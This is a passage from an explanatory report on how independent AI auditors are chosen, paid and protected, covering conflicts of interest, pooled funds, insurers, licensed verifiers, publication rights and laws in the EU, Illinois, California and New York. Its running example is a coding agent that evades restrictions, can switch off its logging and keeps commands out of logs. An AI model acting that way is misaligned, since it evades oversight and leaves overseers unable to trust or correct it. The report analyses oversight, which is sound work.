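People who read randomly chosen transcripts can catch what a developer's search tool misses, but someone has to choose those people, pay them and let them publish. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard. The letter calls for evaluators that no developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with developers, and that control what they write. It also calls for payment that doesn't depend on the findings and for protection from retaliation.

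The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the heads of several evaluation organisations, which would gain if the letter's demands for access and secure funding were met. Under the letter's terms, a developer could still choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. More ambitious proposals would remove one or both of those powers.

### Shares, jobs and side business

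The cheapest safeguard is a register of interests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Each member of the coding agent's audit team might list their shares, past employers, recent job offers and relatives at the company. A register doesn't remove any of these ties, and an insurer who learns from it that a report's lead author once worked for the developer may not know how much less to trust the report.

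Some proposals ban financial ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, bans evaluators from owning shares in those companies. But many of the experts used to work for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time.

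A monitoring specialist who used to work for the coding agent's developer might still hold $2 million of its private shares. The auditor could keep the specialist off that developer's audit and assign them to a rival's, but a harsh report on the rival might raise the value of the specialist's shares. A blind trust wouldn't help while nobody can sell the shares, because the specialist would know exactly what the trust held. The safest course is to keep the specialist off all audits of leading developers until they can sell, but those audits would then lack someone who knows how monitors fail.

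The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other business addresses the kind of conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had with Enron. If Anthropic applied the ban strictly, it would probably have to drop Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. But the letter doesn't define "significant" business. Many firms large enough to supply hundreds of auditors also sell services to AI companies or build products on their models.

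Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. Making auditors wait before they can join a developer makes a job there less tempting, though they can still hope for an offer afterwards. It also makes auditing a worse career unless someone pays them while they wait. Making a developer's employees wait before they can become auditors stops them from judging decisions they recently took part in, but it also keeps them out while their knowledge is freshest.

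A broad rule barring former employees of AI companies from reviewing any AI company could exclude many experienced reviewers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at two of the three. A narrower rule would bar people only from reviewing their former employer. This would prevent most self-review and still let them review other companies, provided they had sold their shares.

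Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotation, so that no assessor works with the same company for too long. Developers have pressed for a rule that would stop evaluators who work inside one AI company from working at another at the same time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about this in October 2026. The rule would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for access, which could have the opposite effect to rotation.

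An evaluator can protect the same secrets with less loss of independence by separating the team that sees them from the rest of its staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. But this also prevents the team's colleagues from checking its reasoning against the evidence.

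### Who chooses and who pays?

Most AI evaluators now get their funding from donations, payments from developers, or both. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternative sources: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the industry. Each arrangement changes whom evaluators have to please, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence about which works.

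| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Whom the checker has to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The developer, by granting access | Foundations and individuals | Donors and the developer |
| Pooled levy | The fund | All participating developers | The fund's board |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer |
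| Licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer and the licensing body |

Donations free an evaluator from relying on fees but can make it dependent on donors. METR spreads this risk across a fairly wide group of supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. El Destape reports that METR also refuses money from employees of the companies it evaluates.

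Other organisations rely more heavily on one source. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A donor who worries about AI might reward alarming findings, so an evaluator that depends on such a donor could judge too harshly. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has instead criticised METR for its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

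Koivula and Tlaie would have developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. Contributions would grow automatically as companies built more data centres. But a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, so the formula would also have to count rent.

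An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide which assessors qualified. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recruit the founding members and supply the first money. This would get the fund started quickly. But a developer could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report, and its members might all prefer an undemanding board. A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, but it would require a law.

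Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, would check governance and security and run tests that don't need this access. Public bodies can get legal powers and security clearances that a private firm may lack, but they are slower to hire and reassign staff. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work.

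CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire someone to do it, and would want an accurate answer because its own capital was at risk. If a developer's coding agent wiped a customer's database, an insurer that had been too lenient would have to pay the customer, whereas a lenient auditor might only lose some reputation.

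Insurers might also pay for safety work that no single developer would. In a separate post, the Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing from them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves on every house. An insurer of several AI companies could similarly gain from research on better monitors, even if each company would rather let another pay for it.

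This incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. If an accident that would cost society $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost to society is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy covers $1 billion would have an expected cost of $1 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than about that much each year to remove the risk.

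The state could cover the rest. Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that developers would have to join if they train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run based on the computing power used, and independent experts would model the risks and do safety research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but if the fee depended on it alone, a developer with an excellent monitor would pay as much as one with none.

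Insurers seem reluctant to take on this role. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers hadn't developed the checks they needed to reduce the risk as well as price it.

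Those problems mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer of the coding agent's developer could demand access to its logs as a condition of cover, and if the law required cover, the developer couldn't easily refuse. The insurer would still have to find people to interpret the logs. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, though two of their many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

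### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Under other proposals, the developer still pays the checker, but the checker must hold a government licence. The government sets the required outcomes, such as a limit on how often an agent may get round its restrictions, and private organisations compete to certify developers against them. Supporters argue that these organisations understand AI better than a government agency could, and that competition would push them to keep improving their tests.

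Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Anthropic's Jack Clark developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a voluntary version by the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* explains that certification would give a developer a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care. A court would assume the developer had been careful enough unless the person suing proved otherwise. California and Connecticut have since enacted laws that use verifiers of this kind.

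Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete on speed and price. A verifier that asks for three more months of tests loses the client to one that doesn't, so each would settle at the lowest standard the government accepts. Customers might not punish a developer for choosing a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people. Scholl adds that Fathom's plan leaves out Hadfield and Clark's idea that a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties without giving up its own income. Under Fathom's plan, a strict verifier's main penalty is to withhold the certificate, and it may lose the client by doing so.

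Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, shares the worry about money, and told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become beholden to the big AI companies and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He wants verifiers to be licensed, so that they could lose their licence if the systems they certified failed to meet the government's standards. Scholl had already objected to this kind of safeguard, on the grounds that the government had certified the credit rating agencies too.

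Whether the licence is enough depends on how quickly the government can spot a lenient verifier, and waiting for accidents is slow. Suppose two verifiers each certify 20 AI systems. Each system has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year if the careful verifier certified it, and a 3% chance if the lenient one did. The careful verifier then has an 82% chance of a year without a serious accident, and the lenient one has a 54% chance. A regulator that waited for accidents would often see no difference between them for years, while the lenient verifier won more clients.

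Scholl's objection is therefore strong against a regulator that looks only at outcomes, but much weaker against one that regularly repeats the verifiers' tests. Even then, verifiers have to believe that the regulator would revoke a licence. They may doubt it if the state licenses only a handful of verifiers, because revoking one licence could leave several developers with nobody to certify them.

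The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers. A developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by declining to take part or by keeping the report to itself, but it could still choose which licensed verifier to hire. CNBC reports that Fathom helped draft the bill and that OpenAI supports its provision on verifiers.

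### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for supervision such as these repeat tests, modeled on the US board that has inspected accounting firms since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could hold bad auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

Another proposed safeguard is an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for each specialty. This would stop a firm that tests well for biological risks from presenting itself as qualified to audit a coding agent's monitor. Under the proposal, the evaluation field itself would set up the programme. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but evaluators would be judging their friends and former colleagues.

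Supervisors would also need a standard for judging auditors. If Cotra is right that the field has no settled methods yet, they often couldn't tell whether an auditor's verdict was correct. They could still check whether the auditor drew its own sample, followed up odd results, and disclosed its ties, and whether it dropped any finding after the developer complained. These checks would catch much of the leniency that comes from dependence, but a diligent auditor with a bad method would still pass.

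Accreditation also has drawbacks. The inspectors would come from the same small pool as the auditors, and a demanding entrance test could exclude a new organisation whose unusual method would have found problems that everyone else missed.

### Contracts that bar vetoes

An auditor with a licence and a guaranteed fee still can't warn anyone if the developer can block its report. In October 2026, METR proposed private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia. In the coding agent's case, an engineer could describe the ignored alarms without a manager in the room, the report would come out while the company still used that version of the agent, and readers would know if a page was missing.

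The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes further. It would allow redactions only for a fixed period and only to protect a few interests, such as security and customers' privacy. It would also let evaluators speak directly to the developer's board, so the directors would hear about the ignored alarms even if the public had to wait.

Reuters' sources say that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. OpenAI says that it doesn't seek approval over the full text and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Anthropic says that familiar evaluators control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. This probation period is understandable where a mistake could leak secrets, but the developer decides when it ends, so new evaluators have a particular reason to be agreeable in their first reports.

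Even narrow redaction rights leave the developer to decide what counts as confidential. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests giving dangerous details to an independent reviewer with security expertise, who would decide what to leave out of the public report. The report would still state the evaluator's conclusion and record any serious disagreement. This would stop a company from hiding embarrassing information by calling it confidential. It would also give another party access to the secrets, and someone independent would have to appoint the reviewer.

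A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back even if their contract has a publication clause. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. Secure funding would keep an evaluator in business, but without a legal right of access, the evaluator might have no systems to test.

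### Independence against capacity

Evaluators have recently become shorter of staff than of money. METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reports, yet it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It plans to spend the money on research, risk assessments and incident investigations. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 staff at the start of the year and has since committed six people to OpenAI.

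A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, so METR's $71 million could in principle pay for as many as 70. But METR has placed six people inside Anthropic, and having that many inside each of five developers would take 30 people, more than 60% of its staff.

Every independence rule makes this shortage worse, at least at first, so it matters how much each rule improves the audit. In an invented example, an auditor that employs many former employees of AI developers finds 80% of breaches and reports 80% of those, so its readers learn of 64% of all breaches. A strict ban on such staff raises the reporting rate to 95% but cuts the share of breaches found to 60%, so readers learn of only 57%. With these figures, the ban helps only if the auditor can still find more than about 67% of breaches without those people.

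One reason to change how auditors are funded and appointed first is that neither change disqualifies anyone who knows how to do the work, whereas broad bans on past employment do. A ban on holding shares in the audited company seems worthwhile even now, since it affects fewer people and the conflict is more direct. Training more auditors would eventually make stricter rules practical. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that small specialist organisations form consortia, so that none of them needs every kind of expertise.

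### One audit from start to finish

Several of these safeguards could work together in an audit of the coding agent. Suppose its developer spends $20 billion a year on AI data centres and equipment, and a law requires it to pay 0.05% of that, or $10 million, into a fund. A public body keeps a list of six accredited auditors. It excludes one that sells consulting to the developer and another whose lead auditor owns shares in the developer. It then picks one of the remaining four at random.

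The fund pays the auditor a flat $1.5 million. A standard contract gives the auditor access to the logs and private interviews, and the developer may request redactions only in listed categories. The auditor examines 500 alarms from the past six months and decides whether the staff handled each one properly.

The public body then picks 100 of the 500 alarms at random and gives their records to a second auditor, who doesn't see the first one's answers. As in the Gujarat experiment, the first auditor knows that someone will repeat part of the work but not which part. If the first auditor wrongly passed 30 ignored alarms, about six of them should turn up in the sample, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 1,000. The chance of catching at least one is 67% if it wrongly passed five, and 20% if it wrongly passed only one.

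The repeat check is therefore good at detecting general leniency, but it is likely to miss a single omission, which might be the most important one. The public body could reduce this risk by always including in the check the alarms that the monitor rated most severe.

The two auditors will sometimes disagree honestly, so the public body should look at the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, there would be about a 1.6% chance of six disagreements all favouring the developer. A result like that would justify a closer look at the first auditor's other work.

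If the second auditor costs another $400,000, the two audits together use about a fifth of the developer's contribution. The rest could pay for the public body's staff, better tests and extra audits after an incident. The developer can no longer choose the auditor, cut its fee or block its report, though it can still lobby the government to shrink the fund or relax the rules.

The developer also still keeps the logs. If someone there deletes a week of embarrassing entries before the audit, both auditors will read the same incomplete record and agree with each other. The public body could require the developer to send it a cryptographic hash each day, which is a short code calculated from that day's logs. The hash would not reveal what the logs contain, but it would no longer match them if anyone changed them later. It would not detect commands that the agent had kept out of the logs.

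## What do laws and standards require of an auditor's independence?

By the end of 2026, lawmakers in Europe and the United States had banned some ties between auditors and the technology companies they audit. None of the laws described here requires auditors to be paid from a common fund or assigned by lot, so the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The laws differ mainly in which other ties they forbid and in who can read the auditor's full report.

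### The EU's rule for large platforms

The most detailed rule on auditor independence is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Google Search. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of whether it has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates.

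The Act sets three specific tests of independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have done these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.

The auditor's promise not to sell certain services to the client for 12 months after the audit is unusual. Without it, an auditor might go easy on a client in the hope of winning a consulting contract soon afterwards. But the promise covers only services related to the audit, so an accounting firm could still earn far more from the same company by giving tax advice than from the audit.

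The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not try to influence the auditor unduly. The auditor declares its interests, explains anything it could not examine, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to state how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

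The company must then publish the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send the European Commission the complete report and its reasons for the removals. If a similar rule covered the coding agent, the developer could hide a week of ignored alarms from the public but not from the regulator. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

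The Commission has issued detailed rules on how the auditors should work, but it doesn't license them. Large accounting firms carried out many of the first audits, whose reports came out in late 2024.

### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act has no comparable rule for the companies that build the most capable models. According to *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing several audit regimes, the Act itself requires outside audits only for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models, the rules on outside evaluators are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

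Signatories to the code whose models could pose risks on a very large scale agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

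Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the developer's judgment. A new version of the coding agent might look as safe as the last one in the developer's own tests, but an outsider would have checked those tests. The exception for failed searches could also matter, because so few organisations do this work. A developer might even cause the shortage by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

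The code does limit how bad those terms can be. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites a reading by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, under which signatories must ensure that evaluators get adequate access, information and time. A signatory must also include any available outside reports in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office, or explain why there are none. The public may see only a summary of that file.

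Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores the code can still try to show that it complied with the Act in some other way.

A developer that follows the code in full has its model evaluated, but the code does not require an audit of the company. For example, the evaluators might establish that the coding agent can switch off its logging, but nobody has to give an opinion on whether the staff who handle the alarms follow the company's policy.

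### Illinois orders yearly audits

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits of AI developers but dropped the requirement in 2025. *AI Audits* reports that an early version of California's SB 53 would have required an annual outside audit from January 2030. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the most advanced models, would also have required an annual outside audit, with a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The memo suggests that dropping the audits made the bills easier to pass and better protected trade secrets, but left regulators relying mostly on what developers wrote about themselves.

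New York has not restored the audit duty to its RAISE Act. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither New York's law nor SB 53 requires annual independent audits.

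Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and sign the report, much as an early version of New York's bill would have required. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028.

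The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. If the developer promises that staff will review every severe alarm from the coding agent within a day, and they take a week, the auditor can report a clear breach. If it promises only "timely" review, the auditor has much less basis for finding one. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so a developer can't leave its monitoring out altogether.

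The Act has two firm rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result. But the Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so a court could decide either that Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools gives it a financial interest in Anthropic or that the phrase covers only shares and loans.

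The rule also applies to the auditor as a firm. The firm's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't expressly bar people from the audit team for owning shares in the developer or having worked there a month earlier. It does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accounting, where such standards require independence. That may let the attorney general argue for stricter rules than the Act states.

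Auditors get access to all materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare six months of alarms with the company's policy. The access clause refers only to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews, whereas the Digital Services Act obliges companies to answer an auditor's questions.

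The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor no express right to object in public, a right METR negotiated for its embedded role at Anthropic.

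Even state officials seem to get only the redacted report. The Act requires the developer to send that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and describes the access they can request as "with redactions". An earlier Illinois bill would have let the attorney general see the full text. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation, though officials who read only the redacted version may never learn that there is something to investigate.

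Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might be fined little more than it saved. By contrast, the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of revenue, so a company with revenue of $500 million could be fined up to $30 million.

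One state's audits could still inform people everywhere, because the developer has to post the report on its website. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws use nearly identical definitions and requirements. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its safety framework in Illinois, California's attorney general may therefore have reason to examine the same conduct.

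### California regulates auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 sets up a public register. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must follow several rules on independence:

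- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control it designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way.
- A firm may not assign someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and had a significant part in the matter under audit.

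These rules are much more specific than those in Illinois. They would keep the engineer who wrote the coding agent's alarm rules off the audit for a year after leaving the developer. After that, it is less clear whether the engineer could take part, because the ban on self-review applies to the registered auditor, which may be a firm that had no part in writing the alarm rules.

Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators weakened this rule. Under the final text, a lead auditor could apply for a job with the developer within days of signing a favourable report. The shorter ban should make auditors easier to recruit, but it does little to protect the audit from an auditor who already hopes to work for the developer.

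Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead. If the state agency that runs the register finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This may work well, because accountants have had independence rules for decades and a regulator can discipline them. But the agency can adopt extra standards for AI auditors, and accountants who qualify for the exemption would apparently not have to follow them.

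An auditor that breaks the rules gets a chance to put things right before it can lose its registration. An auditor must also tell the client about any important gaps in the evidence or access it was given. However, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the audit report, so an insurer would learn about those gaps only if the developer shared it.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and must consider whether an applicant is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organisations to charge those companies market-rate fees if the fees don't depend on the result. The organisations must report changes in their funding to the legislature every year. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, among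 other reasons, when deciding whether to suspend a designation.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early version of the bill, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of the designated bodies had certified its model. The final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A lenient verifier can therefore do less harm, because its certificate no longer protects the developer in the same way, but developers also have less reason to hire a verifier.

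Illinois requires audits but has not created a regulator for the auditors. California has created one, though it does not require audits, and its register probably won't fill the gap in Illinois because it concerns audits under California's own laws. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill still before Congress, would combine the two approaches by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

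No deadline under the Illinois audit rules or California's two laws had passed by December 2026, so there is no record yet of how officials interpret them.

### Voluntary commitments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, describes four layers of checks. The National Law Review sets them out:

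1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal and external auditors.

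The second and fourth layers together come close to the internal audit function that Schuett recommended in 2023. If a company applied them to the coding agent, people outside the monitoring team would also measure how much its monitor misses, and the directors would see the result.

The Accord is not legally binding and has no penalties. It has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, what an auditor may see, or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could hire an auditor that gets half its income from that company, keep the report secret, and still claim to have met the commitment. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now, evaluators have to negotiate their own protections, as Apollo did with OpenAI.

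Evaluators have also written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators can use it in negotiations, and readers can use it to judge whether an evaluation had a fair chance of finding problems. But it gives evaluators no power to enforce those conditions, as SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model showed.

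Some developers' objections to wider access may become easier to answer. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's owner. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the setup hid AVERI's test questions from Google while preventing AVERI from copying the model. MINT Lab reports that AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The test used a small model on a single chip, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model use from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

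An enclave of this kind protects the test and the model, but it wouldn't help an Illinois auditor who needs to read the developer's emails about the alarms.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has tried to define an independent auditor of algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

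The city's rules require an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. As in Illinois, the company can choose and pay the auditor, and the rules don't stop the auditor from working for the company afterwards.

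The audit's central calculation is a simple ratio of selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum.

Few employers seem to have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or weigh heavily on it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had no duty to comply.

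Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and others involved in these audits for *Auditing Work*. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. People in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played. The city's definition excluded people with certain ties but didn't specify what an auditor should know or do.

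Enforcement was also weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because job applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them.

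The law failed because very few audits became public. Nobody could compare them, so this evidence doesn't show whether auditors with ties to employers wrote lenient reports. Illinois will probably do better at making audits public, because its law will cover only a handful of developers, and revenue and computing power are easier to verify than how much a recruiter relied on a score. The attorney general is therefore likely to notice if a report is missing, but will find it much harder to tell if one is too lenient.

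### What the rules leave out

| | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a check, and when | Largest platforms and search engines, yearly | Signatories with the riskiest models, with two exceptions | Large AI developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody; rules for auditors start in 2028 and 2029 | Companies that build and deploy frontier models, with no timetable |
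| Who chooses and pays | The company | The developer chooses | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company chooses |
| Forbidden ties | Related services for 12 months before and after; more than ten years of audits; result-based fees | Evaluator must be independent | Financial interests between the firms; result-based fees | Ties that impair judgment; self-review; recent relevant jobs; job-seeking during the audit; result-based fees for designated verifiers | None listed |
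| Access | Data, premises and answers to questions | Adequate access, information and time | Materials reasonably necessary | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | Not specified |
| Publication | Redacted report; full version to the Commission | File to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Summary and redacted report | Not required | Not required |
| Who supervises the auditor | No dedicated body | No dedicated body | No dedicated body in the audit rules | A state agency, or the accountancy board | Nobody |
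| Maximum penalty | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor's removal from the register | None |

Nobody on this list has to repeat any of the auditor's work. In Gujarat, auditors knew that a second team would repeat some of their readings. An Illinois auditor who passes 30 ignored alarms can expect no such check, and the attorney general will usually have only a redacted report to help spot the mistake.

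The ban on result-based fees, which appears in three of the five columns, also solves only part of the problem, because an auditor in Illinois will still want the company's business the next year, as Andersen wanted Enron's. MINT Lab reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Someone else would have to choose the auditor, but the rule would not require a new fund.

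Illinois and California also wrote their rules for people and firms. Neither the Illinois audit rules nor California's two laws mention auditors using a developer's own AI model to search the developer's records. An auditor who does this could comply with every ban on shares, jobs and consulting and still have the same blind spots as the coding agent.
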